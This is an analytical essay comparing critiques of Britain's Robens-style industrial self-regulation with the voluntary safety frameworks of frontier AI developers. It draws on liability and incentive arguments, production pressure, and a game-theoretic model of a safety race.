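# What critiques of industrial self-regulation teach about voluntary AI safety frameworks

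## Robens-style self-regulation and the safety frameworks of AI developers

In July 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens published its report on safety and health at work. Robens was a former trade union official and Labour minister who had run the nationalised coal industry. The Robens Report urged Britain to rely less on detailed safety rules and more on self-regulation, in which employers and workers would manage risks themselves under general legal duties, with an inspectorate in reserve. Parliament followed most of the advice in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which still governs British workplaces. Critics have attacked the committee's assumptions ever since, mostly arguing that it trusted employers too much.

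A similar arrangement has developed in artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write their own safety frameworks. These set out how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The frameworks and the Robens system have different legal backing. Many of the criticisms of Robens seem to fit the frameworks too, but that is weak evidence that they do.

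### The Robens Report and the Act of 1974

About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain when Barbara Castle, the Secretary of State for Employment and Productivity, appointed the Robens committee in May 1970. Half a million more were injured each year, and the country lost 23 million working days a year to industrial injury and disease, according to *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022). Reported factory accidents had also risen, reaching 268,648 in 1964, almost a third more than in 1963 and the highest figure since the Second World War. *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015) notes that better reporting, busier factories and a hard winter all contributed to that rise. The true number of accidents was unknown, since a 1962 government survey found that employers were reporting fewer than 60 per cent of those they should have.

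The law had grown piece by piece, often after a disaster. By 1970 it consisted of nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations, and in England alone five government departments and seven inspectorates enforced it. A new regulation under the main Acts took five years on average to get from first draft to final form, and one took fifteen. Sirrs points out in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* that some 8 million workers, almost a third of the workforce, still had no statutory protection, including people who worked in schools and hospitals.

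Robens and his colleagues also cited the finding that only one in six of the accidents employers reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation. The committee took this to mean that the law wrongly concentrated on machine guards and ventilation and neglected training and management. The figure only partly supports that reading, because the rules may have covered too little, which is an argument for wider law. The committee recommended wider law as well.

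The Robens committee's main conclusion was that outside agencies could not raise standards much further by issuing prohibitions. "We need a more effectively self-regulating system," the committee wrote. This conclusion rested on the beliefs that apathy was the chief cause of accidents and that the interests of employers and workers coincide more on safety than on most other matters. Critics have challenged both beliefs.

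The practical proposals were more formal than the word self-regulation suggests. Employers would write a safety policy, make it available to their staff, and have a duty to consult them. A single Act would state general principles and leave the detail to a smaller set of regulations and, wherever possible, to voluntary codes of practice. A single national authority, with trade unionists and managers on its board, would absorb the separate inspectorates. Its inspectors would mainly advise. If advice failed, they could issue an improvement notice, ordering an employer to fix a fault, or a prohibition notice, stopping dangerous work. They would prosecute only as a last resort, for "flagrant, wilful or reckless" offences.

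Most of these recommendations became law. *Unravelling the maze* (Myers, 2022), which Myers wrote with other former staff of the safety inspectorate, reviews them in turn and concedes that outsiders may judge differently. Injured workers had relied on the common-law duty of care to claim damages, and the Act's general duties turned it into criminal law. Employers owe these duties "so far as is reasonably practicable", which lets them weigh a risk against the time, trouble and expense of reducing it. Approved codes of practice gained some legal standing, because a court may treat them as evidence of what a duty requires.

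The committee had wanted a single body, but Parliament created two. The Health and Safety Commission made policy, and employers and unions had three seats each on it. The Health and Safety Executive employed the inspectors who enforced the law. The two bodies later merged. The joint making of safety policy by government, employers and unions is called tripartism. The committee also wanted companies to publish accident figures in their annual reports. The Act gave ministers the power to require this, but they never used it, and Parliament repealed the power in 1985.

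Robens favoured self-regulation for only some hazards. For explosives, toxic chemicals and other hazards that could kill on a large scale, the committee proposed central control, with licences for some premises and a special unit of inspectors. Anyone who marketed a new industrial chemical would have to give the authority basic information about it. Sirrs observes that Robens called for stronger legal requirements on major hazards than before. Robens is therefore an awkward precedent for leaving AI developers to regulate themselves, because most of them present their frameworks as a response to severe or catastrophic risks, the kind for which the committee wanted tighter state control.

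### What a safety framework contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. METR has a stake in the idea, but it quotes the documents at length. Most of the twelve frameworks follow the same logic.

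A company first identifies threats, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon or mount cyberattacks, or a model automating AI research at the level of a human expert. For each threat, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

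The next component is evaluations, which companies use to test whether a model is near a threshold. A framework may schedule them during training, before release or afterwards. Seven of the twelve companies also commit to testing for the full extent of a model's capabilities, since a less thorough test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

If a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. Others restrict what users can get out of the model. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches its High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches the next level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

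All twelve companies promise some deployment safeguards and some kind of oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when they would halt a release, and eight say when they would halt development. METR's tally records only whether an element is present, not how strong it is, so these numbers make the weaker frameworks look better than they are.

Every framework also contains a procedure for changing it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical survey of AI governance, lists such one-sided revision among the weaknesses of the whole approach. Revision is not a fault in itself, since knowledge of these risks changes, and Robens also wanted codes of practice kept under constant review. But in Britain a public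 commission with union members approved the codes, whereas a developer can rewrite a purely voluntary framework without anyone else's consent.

The promise to publish frameworks dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments; four more joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026), and each company chooses its own thresholds.

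In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a framework, and others may have published one since. The number more than doubled during that year, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), a news summary of an update to the International AI Safety Report. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, shows that six of the other eight signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had a framework for on-device AI.

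A fair share of the promised frameworks have therefore been published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them and calculated that a company which adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. The low scores may reflect a strict scale, but the paper also criticises many commitments as too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept them, and that criticism does not depend on the scale. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, also rates how far companies have put their frameworks into practice, but its top rating relies on what the companies reported in a survey.

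### Three degrees of self-regulation

People use the term "self-regulation" for arrangements that have little in common. It helps to distinguish them by who writes the rules and what happens to a company that breaks them.

The weakest form of self-regulation is a company's own promise, which the company writes, may rewrite, and can break at risk only to its reputation. British industry tried this before Robens. From 1956 a national advisory council urged firms to set up joint safety committees of managers and workers. Eight years later a survey found that the largest firms had fewer such committees than at the start. In 1966 the Minister of Labour threatened to make them compulsory, and by 1969 the number had risen from 5,826 to 9,847. Sirrs concludes that voluntary effort failed on its own and worked only under the threat of legislation. His figures count committees, not accidents, so they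 show only that employers who had ignored a request acted when they expected a law.

Goal-setting law goes further, because the state sets the required result and leaves only the means to the company. A British employer may choose its own safety arrangements, but it commits an offence if it leaves workers exposed to a danger it could reasonably have removed, however good its written policy.

Under enforced self-regulation, a company writes its own rules, a public regulator approves them, and breaches can be punished. Britain has something close to this for its most dangerous industries. As Myers mentions, companies in these industries must submit a safety report or safety case to the regulator, explaining in writing how they control their hazards.

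Since 1974, British safety law has mostly set goals, with a stricter regime for major hazards. Frontier AI developers started with promises and made more in the Seoul commitments. Some law has since followed. California's SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework contains but requires the company to follow it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. The law creates no new liability for harm, according to *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Skadden.

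California's developers must follow the safety frameworks they write, as under enforced self-regulation, but no regulator has to approve those frameworks first. Unlike goal-setting law, the statute also sets no level of safety that developers must reach. A developer could therefore write an undemanding framework, follow it and stay within the law, whereas a British employer who did the same with a safety policy could still be prosecuted.

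"Voluntary" therefore means different things in the two cases. Ashton insists that Robens never took the word to mean optional. A voluntary code spelled out a duty that the employer already had, and a court could hold a departure from the code against the employer. Under an AI company's voluntary commitment, there may be no duty at all. Although AI developers' commitments have less legal backing, not every criticism of the British system applies more strongly to them. Several of the objections concern what happens when inspectors or unions stop doing their part. A system that never had inspectors or unions cannot fail in that way, though it may fail in a worse way.

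### The critics and the transfer test

Sirrs describes the main critics, who fall roughly into two camps. The radicals start from a conflict between profit and safety, and Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong titled their 1973 book *Safety or Profit*. Patrick Kinnersly, in *The Hazards of Work*, published the same year, called the identity of interest "a dangerous myth". Steve Tombs and David Whyte, writing in 2010 about British policy under New Labour, argued that the Robens philosophy had served as a blueprint for deregulation in the 1980s and 1990s. They use the term "regulatory degradation" for the decay of a self-regulatory system when one of its partners drops out, for example when budget cuts keep inspectors from enforcing the law.

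The other camp consists of lawyers and scholars of organisations. Anthony Woolf, in the *Industrial Law Journal* in 1973, called the report "the wrong approach". Robert Baldwin, in *Rules and Government* (1995), thought the committee's wish for consensus had given it a distorted, almost "starry-eyed" picture of rules and enforcement. Sandra Dawson, Paul Willman and colleagues were milder critics. Their 1988 book on the limits of self-regulation also credited safety law with relative stability through turbulent years.

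The Robens committee anticipated the charge of deregulation. "We are not advocating a slacker approach," it wrote, and it argued that if industry dealt with more of its own problems, inspectors could concentrate on the serious ones. This argument assumes that governments will keep enough inspectors in post, which Tombs and Whyte deny.

Sirrs, who belongs to neither camp, asks why the report convinced so many people in 1972 and finds the answer largely in the archives of the committee's sponsors. Factory inspectors had preferred persuasion to prosecution since the nineteenth century. By the 1960s they also believed that the law was yielding diminishing returns, because almost two-thirds of reported factory accidents were everyday ones, such as falls and lifting injuries, which they thought legislation could seldom prevent. Civil servants from the Department of Employment ran the committee's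 secretariat and wrote its early papers. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) asked for more inspectors and higher fines, but the committee quickly set that aside. By January 1971, seven months after its first meeting, the committee had settled some of its most important conclusions.

The political climate also favoured self-regulation. Ministers were anxious about British productivity, and Robens presented safety as part of efficient management. The TUC and the employers' confederation disagreed with details of the report but wrote jointly to the government to press for legislation. Criticism at the time was sparse by comparison, though in a Commons debate of May 1973 the Labour backbencher Neil Kinnock summed up the philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety." In his other study, Sirrs describes the committee as cognitively "captured" by the ideas of its sponsoring department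 and the factory inspectors. This explains how the belief in self-regulation spread but does not settle whether it was true, a question Sirrs leaves to others.

The critics' works, published between 1973 and 2010, deal with British workplaces, and applying them to frontier AI developers goes beyond anything the critics claimed. A resemblance between a factory's safety policy and an AI company's framework is not enough to justify doing so. An objection counts against AI companies only if the conditions that made it true of British industry also hold for frontier developers in late 2026.

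The same test can be applied to arguments for self-regulation, and only some of Robens's pass it. His argument that Britain had too much safety law, which led employers to leave safety to the state, does not transfer to AI. It requires a mass of detailed law, which frontier developers have never faced. The first framework appeared two years before SB 53, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to June 2026, describes the American state laws passed by then as modest and mirroring industry practice.

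Robens also argued that detailed rules could not keep up with technology. The chief inspector of factories had warned in 1970 of an industrial system "where virtually anything is possible". Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework on similar grounds, as a way to stay flexible while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. Detailed rules plainly cannot keep up with AI, and the problem is probably worse than it was for British chemical plants. But the general duties of the 1974 Act have needed only minimal amendment in fifty years, Ashton reports, because they specify a result and no technology. Fast change is therefore a reason to keep detailed technical rules out of statutes, but not to do without a general duty backed by criminal law, which Robens used the same argument to recommend.

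## Do those who create a risk share an interest with those who bear it?

Robens trusted employers to manage more of workplace safety themselves, partly because he saw "a greater natural identity of interest" between employers and workers on safety than on most other matters. His committee concluded that there was no legitimate room for bargaining over safety, but plenty of room for joint inspections and for working out solutions together.

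The committee never set this out as a formal argument, but its reasoning is easy to reconstruct. An accident injures a worker and leaves the employer with lost production, damaged plant and an investigation. Both sides therefore want fewer accidents. People who want the same thing can achieve more by pooling what they know than an inspector can by forcing one of them to act. The law should therefore encourage cooperation and keep compulsion for the few who refuse it.

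The words "the same thing" are ambiguous between three claims. Interests might be identical, so that any safety decision that suits the employer also suits the worker. The committee did not go that far, since it only compared safety with other matters. Interests might merely overlap, so that both sides would rather avoid an accident if avoiding it cost nothing. That is true of almost every employer, including ruthless ones. Or interests might agree at the margin, so that both sides would spend the same amount on the next unit of safety, such as one more machine guard or another day's training.

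The argument requires employers and workers to agree on how much safety to buy. They seldom disagree that injuries should be prevented, but they do disagree about whether a particular guard is worth its price or the lost output. A purely self-interested employer buys safety until the next measure would cost more than it saves in compensation, wages and disruption. The worker would suffer the injury and doesn't pay for the guard, so would want the employer to buy more. The two sides therefore have something to bargain about, though the worker's preferred amount isn't necessarily the right one. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Economic aspects of occupational health and safety*, no society can afford to prevent every loss from accidents and illness at work, and someone who pays nothing for safety may ask for too much of it.

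The Robens committee itself described this gap when it discussed costs. It observed that when a worker dies, the employer loses output only until a replacement starts, whereas the nation loses that worker's output for good. Employers also paid into the state injury fund at flat rates, so a negligent firm contributed no more than a careful one. The committee asked the government to study rates that varied with a firm's record, and noted that firms in Germany with poor records could pay up to four times the basic rate. Such a scheme brings the employer's interest closer to the worker's, which would be unnecessary if the two were already the same.

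The committee did not rely on shared interest alone, either. It complained that the penalties for the worst offences were too small to have any real impact on larger firms. In *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, the Australian lawyer Payne (2018) cited this part of the report to a Queensland parliamentary inquiry to support criminal penalties in extreme cases of wage theft.

Robens also argued that outside agencies can do only so much, and that argument would hold even if employers and workers had no interests in common. Refuting the identity of interest therefore shows that employers need pressure from somewhere, but not that inspectors can supply all of it.

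### The critics' replies

Kinnersly, quoted by Sirrs, objected to the "dangerous myth" because it supported another one, that carelessness causes most accidents and so they would stop if everyone pulled together. *Safety or Profit*, Housden's (1974) review of the work by Nichols and Armstrong, makes the same connection. It reports their argument that the committee blamed accidents on apathy because it had already denied that workers and employers had conflicting interests. The reasoning is good. If both sides want the same amount of safety and accidents still happen, inattention is the obvious explanation. If they want different amounts, some accidents will result from a deliberate decision to accept a risk, and a campaign against apathy will not prevent them.

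Nichols and Armstrong tested the diagnosis on a large firm with progressive managers, a well-developed safety organisation and safety-conscious workers. The firm still had plenty of accidents, and Nichols and Armstrong blamed the pressure to keep up production for each of the five they described. Five accidents chosen by critics can't establish how common this was, but they do show that accidents can happen without apathy.

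Woolf's 1973 article makes a related criticism. Sirrs lists it among the early commentaries behind a charge that historians have since repeated, that talk of apathy blamed the victims. The charge is partly unfair because, as Sirrs points out, the committee held managers at least as responsible as workers. Ashton quotes its remark that employers "must first look to their own attitudes". But blaming apathetic managers instead of apathetic workers still assumes that the two groups share an interest in safety, when a director can pay full attention to safety and still decide that a machine guard costs too much.

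Tombs and Whyte (2010), in *A deadly consensus*, attack the policies that grew from the assumption that those who create a risk share an interest with those who bear it. On that assumption, most companies will obey safety law voluntarily, out of enlightened self-interest or conscience, and inspectors should concentrate on the few that don't. Tombs and Whyte argue that this approach became dominant because it was politically convenient, and that no evidence showed it was likely to work. They add that it suits free-market doctrine, in which opposed parties reach a mutually beneficial arrangement with little help from the state.

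A convenient belief can still be true, so this part of their case explains why the belief is popular better than it shows that the belief is false. Their point about regulatory degradation is stronger. If unions and inspectors stop pushing for safety, the employer decides how safe the workplace will be based on its own calculations. This objection holds only if those calculations leave out part of the harm and the people harmed have no other way to make the employer count it.

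Defenders of Robens have mostly answered their critics with moral arguments. In 2022 the chief executive of NEBOSH, an examining body for safety qualifications, adopted the critics' mocking phrases and called for more "pulling together" around a "starry eyed" vision, because everyone has a responsibility to keep others safe. That may well be right, but people can have a responsibility without having an interest in meeting it, and they most need reminding of it when it conflicts with their interests.

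### The claim that safety pays

A more hard-headed defence, which doesn't rely on goodwill, is that accidents cost employers so much that any employer who knew the true figure would prevent them to save money. The Robens committee encouraged employers' associations to spread this message, and collected some early estimates of the cost. The soap and candle trade put the cost of an accident that kept someone off work at between £50 and £350, and the shipbuilders' training board thought accidents cost that industry £9 million a year.

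The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took up the theme in 2002 with a "ready reckoner", a leaflet and website that helped small and medium-sized firms work out what accidents cost them. Personnel Today's *Calculating the cost of health and safety failures* (2002) reported HSE's estimate that safety failures cost employers up to £6.5 billion a year. The safety charity RoSPA still makes the case in *The Cost of Accidents and Ill-health*, which says that most organisations don't know what accidents really cost them and cites an HSE estimate that uninsured losses are ten times what firms pay in premiums. Trade unions have also used the argument. In *Health and safety is not a burden to business*, Prospect welcomed a finding that accidents and ill health cost businesses nearly £8 billion a year.

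Those who create a risk may share some interest with those who bear it, because safety can pay. The British Safety Council's *The business benefits health and safety literature review* found some evidence that spending on safety earns a positive return, although it is hard to say which costs and benefits to attribute to safety. The organisations in an HSE-funded study did not see the cost of accidents as a primary reason to act. But HSE researchers also had organisations record their costs as they arose, in forty case studies, and some of these organisations changed how they thought and behaved as a result. Part of the problem is therefore that organisations don't know these costs, and better accounting can help.

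Telling employers the total cost of accidents can only help up to a point, because an employer deciding whether to buy a machine guard needs to know what the guard costs and how many accidents it would prevent. A firm may lose £1 million a year to accidents and still find that the next precaution costs more than it saves. A well-informed employer would already take the precautions that save it money, but its interests conflict with its workers' over any further precautions.

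Tombs and Whyte cite Cutler and James's 1996 critique of HSE's accident-cost figures for a related problem, that a new rule's costs to business are usually easier to calculate than its economic or social benefits. They argue that this imbalance favoured less regulation once governments began to weigh the costs and benefits of every proposed rule. They object to the ready reckoner for a similar reason, because it presents profit as the reason to obey the law and so gives employers no reason to obey when obeying isn't profitable.

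HSE's own figures suggest how often that might be. When its study *The Costs of Accidents at Work* came out, The Herald reported that including the losses to victims, the health service and social security raised earlier estimates of between £4 billion and £10 billion a year to between £10 billion and £15 billion. A later HSE report concluded that employers bore less than a quarter of the cost to society of work-related injury and illness, according to the campaigning magazine Hazards. The trade journal SHP reports that HSE's cost model assigns 57 per cent of the cost to the individual. These figures depend on how one prices pain and lost years of life, and the first two come from different periods, but in all of them employers bear only part of the cost. Whyte, quoted in another Hazards article, says the rest never appears in a company's accounts because the law lets the company pass it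 on.

Economists reply that if workers know a job is dangerous and can go elsewhere, the employer has to pay them more to stay, and so bears some of their expected loss through higher wages. Econlib, an economics reference site, calls these incentives substantial but concedes that they do not always produce the optimal amount of safety. The argument is fair where workers understand the risk and have other offers, but it fails for a worker exposed to a dust whose effects appear twenty years later.

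### The same argument about AI

One argument that AI developers share an interest in safety with those who bear the risks is that unsafe products lose customers. This works for faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves, such as a model leaking a client's data or writing broken code. It works badly for the risks that most safety frameworks address. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, that customer gets what they wanted, and the victims may never have used the product.

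In the other version, a catastrophe would ruin the developer along with everyone else, and might kill the people who run the company, so they have every reason to prevent it. Leading developers do describe the danger this way. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not claim that the danger makes outside control unnecessary, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate hearing that month that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models.

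Some of the developers' own staff reject the idea that a company's interests will keep it careful. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Although they accepted that the risks might extend to human extinction, they warned that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

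The closest parallel in industrial safety is Hopkins's *For whom does safety pay?*, which examines major accidents, including the Zeebrugge ferry sinking, the Bhopal gas leak, the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and a mine disaster in Australia. Hopkins argues that safety may well pay in the abstract, but that this is irrelevant unless it pays for the people who make the decisions, and all too often it doesn't. Catastrophes are rare, so a manager who cuts a precaution saves money this year and will probably never see the disaster it might have prevented. Because Hopkins chose cases in which disaster struck, they don't show how many companies with similar incentives took proper care. AI developers should still be asked his question of how much of the loss from a disaster would fall on whoever decides to launch.

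### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a developer can launch a model now or spend some months making it safer. Launching now would earn the company an extra $10 billion but add a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $2,000 billion. The company is worth $500 billion, so that is the most it can lose.

The company's expected loss is 1 per cent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. That is less than the $10 billion it gains, so launching is in its financial interest, with an expected profit of $5 billion. The expected loss to society as a whole is 1 per cent of $2,000 billion, or $20 billion. Even with the company's $10 billion gain included, the launch leaves society $10 billion worse off on average.

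The company in this example does want to avoid the catastrophe. If the added risk were above 2 per cent, it would hold the model back without being told to. Society would want it to wait at anything above 0.5 per cent. Their interests therefore agree over most of the range and conflict only between 0.5 and 2 per cent, which is where the decision falls.

The same gap appears if the company considers a single extra precaution. Suppose more testing would cut the added risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. That reduction is worth $10 billion to society, but the company should be willing to pay only up to $2.5 billion for it. If the testing costs $6 billion, the company will skip it. The reduction is worth four times as much to society as to the company because the company bears a quarter of the loss, which is close to the upper limit of what HSE thought British employers bore.

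The example leaves out several things, some of which favour the developer. Users usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. If having the model a few months sooner were worth more than $10 billion to them beyond the price, society would gain from the early launch too. Only the benefit of those few months counts, since users would get the rest from a later launch anyway. The example also leaves out rivals, who might take some of the $10 billion if the company waited.

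Limits on liability can weaken a company's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. The example assumes that a catastrophe would cost the company everything it has, but that may require a liability law, and California's SB 53 is not one. If nobody can prove which model caused a disaster, the company might lose far less than $500 billion, and its expected loss would fall below $5 billion. Stricter liability would help, but only up to the point of bankruptcy, because a company worth $500 billion cannot pay $2,000 billion in damages. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the remainder, but the Robens committee's worry about insurance would then apply, because insurers could hardly base a premium on a company's record of catastrophes.

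Damage to the company's reputation doesn't add to the $500 billion loss, which already includes everything the company owns, including its good name. Reputation gives a developer a stronger reason to prevent smaller accidents that it would survive, because customers can then see what went wrong and leave.

### Workers, the public and executives

British workers had several ways to make employers take workers' losses into account. They could ask for more pay for dangerous work, sue after an injury, complain to an inspector or a union, and sometimes refuse a job. They also knew the site, often better than the managers did. As critics complained, none of these channels worked perfectly, but each made the employer bear part of the worker's loss.

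Most people exposed to a catastrophic risk from AI have no such channel. They have no contract with the developer, receive no wage for bearing the risk, and cannot inspect the site or move away from the danger. The Robens committee claimed an identity of interest only between employers and workers, who dealt with each other every day. It did not extend the claim to people who lived near a chemical works, and it wanted tighter state control of such large-scale hazards. A developer who argues that its interests match the public's is therefore making a bolder claim than Robens did, about people with less influence over the outcome. The critics' objection applies even more strongly to AI catastrophes that the company's leaders would survive.

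The defenders' argument is much stronger for extinction than it ever was for factories. A factory owner did not lose a finger when a worker did. If AI killed everyone, it would kill the chief executive too, so the company's value would no longer limit what the decision-maker could lose. But extinction is only one of the harms the safety frameworks are meant to prevent. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could do enormous damage and leave most people alive, including most executives.

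People who face the same risk of death can still disagree about whether to take it, because they may not agree about what they would get in return. An executive who accepts a 1 per cent chance of dying may gain a fortune, a place in history and early access to whatever the technology makes possible. People take comparable risks to climb high mountains. Everyone else faces the same 1 per cent chance for a much smaller expected gain, and across about eight billion people it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. An executive who cares about those deaths, as many developers say they do, will weigh them. But that executive would be acting from conscience, while the argument from shared risk relies on self-interest alone.

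The decision to launch also depends on who estimates the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the company in the example puts the added risk at 0.25 per cent when it is really 1 per cent. By its own estimate, society's expected loss is only $5 billion, half of what the launch earns. The company would launch in good faith even if it had to bear the whole loss itself, so making its interests match everyone else's would not change the decision.

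People who build frontier models seem likely to be optimistic in this way, because those who think the technology will probably end in disaster are less inclined to found an AI company or stay at one. But developers also know their own systems better than outsiders do, and their lower estimates may sometimes be right. A factory owner who was too optimistic could at least use the accident book to correct his estimate. Nobody has a record of extinctions to check an estimate against, so a developer can sincerely fear the risk and still badly misjudge its size.

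## Pressure to produce and compete against commitments to safety

A company can want to prevent accidents, estimate their probability correctly and still have them, because its staff also have a product to deliver. Production pressure, the push to maintain output, stay on schedule or hold market position, competes with safety in daily decisions. Critics object that this pressure weakens a safety commitment without anyone deciding to drop it. If a manager skips a check to meet a deadline and nothing goes wrong, the next check is easier to skip. Because nobody can point to the accident that a check prevented, the benefit of the check is harder to see than a missed deadline.

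This objection holds only if safety takes time or money needed for output, and if nobody pushes for safety as hard as managers, customers and rivals push for output.

### Apathy as the cause of accidents

The Robens committee mainly blamed apathy instead. Accidents are rare in any one person's experience, so people stop thinking about them. The committee believed that detailed law made this apathy worse, in which case adding rules could even increase accidents.

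Sirrs traces the diagnosis of apathy to the factory inspectors and the safety movement, who had long spoken of a "human factor" in accidents. In the 1920s and 1930s some psychologists went further, claiming that certain people were prone to accidents. By the early 1960s the government was running an "industrial self-help campaign", with posters, exhibitions and conferences, to make industry more conscious of safety. In 1963 the chief inspector of factories called this consciousness "a form of foresight or alertness". The accident figures can't show whether the campaign worked, because it also improved reporting.

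Before the committee first met, Robens had expressed a view close to what critics later accused it of believing. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) quotes a book he published in June 1970, which claimed that "very often the incapacitated man is responsible for his own personal tragedy". The committee's report was fairer to workers because, as Sirrs notes, it held that managers set the standard of behaviour for everyone else. It warned that if directors took no interest in safety, junior managers and workers would not either.

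The apathy diagnosis therefore partly answers the objection. A director who insists on safety can stop a foreman from sacrificing it for output. But the director is also responsible for output, and the committee expected safety and output to go together, since accidents waste labour and a badly run workshop is usually both dangerous and slow. The committee's argument is weakest when safety requires someone to stop work. Halting a machine for ten minutes certainly loses ten minutes of output, while the accident it guards against probably would not have happened that day.

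### Five accidents in a well-run firm

The firm that Nichols and Armstrong studied was a hard test for the claim that apathy causes accidents, because its managers and workers already took safety seriously. According to Housden, their pamphlet recounts the five accidents largely in the workers' own words. The workers were trying to keep production going, which can look like carelessness. In an invented example, a machine jams near the end of a shift that is already behind. Shutting it down properly would take ten minutes, so a worker reaches in while it is running and loses a finger. An investigator who looks only at the moment of injury will record inattention or a broken rule, and will miss the production target they would have found by asking what the worker was trying to do.

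The Robens Report expected foremen to promote safe working. Nichols and Armstrong also objected to this, arguing that foremen had deliberately distanced themselves from the workers, the only people able to resist the pressure to produce. Foremen were responsible for output, so the committee was relying on people who were under that pressure themselves.

*2000 Accidents*, a larger 1971 study by the National Institute of Industrial Psychology, similarly concluded that accidents arose from the continuous pressures of production. But production pressure is also present on the many days when nobody is hurt. Measuring its effect would require comparing accident rates under high and low pressure, and neither finding rests on such a comparison. The findings do show that apathy is a poor explanation for many accidents.

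Housden, writing in a Marxist journal, adds that a capitalist economy necessarily imposes this pressure on firms. This explanation is too narrow, because a nationalised coal mine must also deliver output. Private ownership and competition can make the pressure worse, but any organisation with a target will face some of it.

### A model of the race

Much of the pressure on a frontier developer comes from rivals. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this pressure using evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing well.

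In the model, two companies race to complete an AI system that takes W steps to build. A company that works safely pays c per round and completes one step, while a company that ignores safety pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. In each round, the companies share a small market benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize, B, which they split if they finish together. A company that ignores safety has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The basic version of the model compares companies that always work safely with companies that never do.

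The last column of this table uses the paper's values for most quantities (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000) and a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

| Company | Rival | Company's average payoff per round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | 61 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p) × (sB/2W + b/2) | 31 |

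If its rival respects safety, a company gets a payoff of 61 by ignoring safety and 51 by respecting it. If its rival ignores safety, the company gets 31 by doing the same and almost nothing by respecting it. Ignoring safety gives the higher payoff in both cases, so both companies do it and get 31 each, instead of the 51 each would get if both respected safety. Both would prefer a safe race to the one they are in, and neither is apathetic about safety.

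With these values, Han and colleagues find that unsafe work spreads and leaves the companies better off when the probability of disaster is below about a third. Above about 78 per cent, safe work spreads without intervention. In between, safe work would leave the companies better off collectively, but unsafe work tends to spread.

In the model, companies can then pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both companies make it. A company that pledges and then ignores safety can face a sanction from its rival or an outside institution, while one that refuses to pledge faces none.

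Without the sanction, a company could pledge, break its pledge while its rival slows down, and collect the payoff of 61. The sanction removes that temptation by slowing the company that cheats. In one of the paper's examples, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the sanctioning company's speed from 1 to 0.7, so the sanctioning company ends up ahead. In another, imposing the sanction brings a company to a stop, and some cheats survive.

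In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to pledge, work safely with anyone else who pledges, punish those who break the pledge, and ignore safety when a rival refuses to pledge. Two companies that follow this strategy get about 51 each, minus any cost of making the pledge. A company that refuses to pledge gets 31 against them, because they respond by ignoring safety. Refusing is therefore no longer an advantage, and safe work can spread.

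Han and colleagues argue for voluntary commitments over blanket penalties. A regulator seldom knows early on how dangerous a technology is, and if the danger is low, punishing all risk-taking holds back useful innovation. Penalizing only broken pledges leaves companies free to take risks openly.

Companies' freedom to choose whether to join is much harder to defend when a disaster would also harm other people. In the model, a disaster harms only the company that took the risk, which is why a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as low. At a 10 per cent chance, two unsafe companies each gain about 18 more per round than two safe ones. If outsiders also lost about two and a half times the value of the prize in a disaster, their expected loss would cancel this gain. Most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would probably fall on outsiders, for the reasons given in the previous section, so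 leaving the choice to each company would be reckless.

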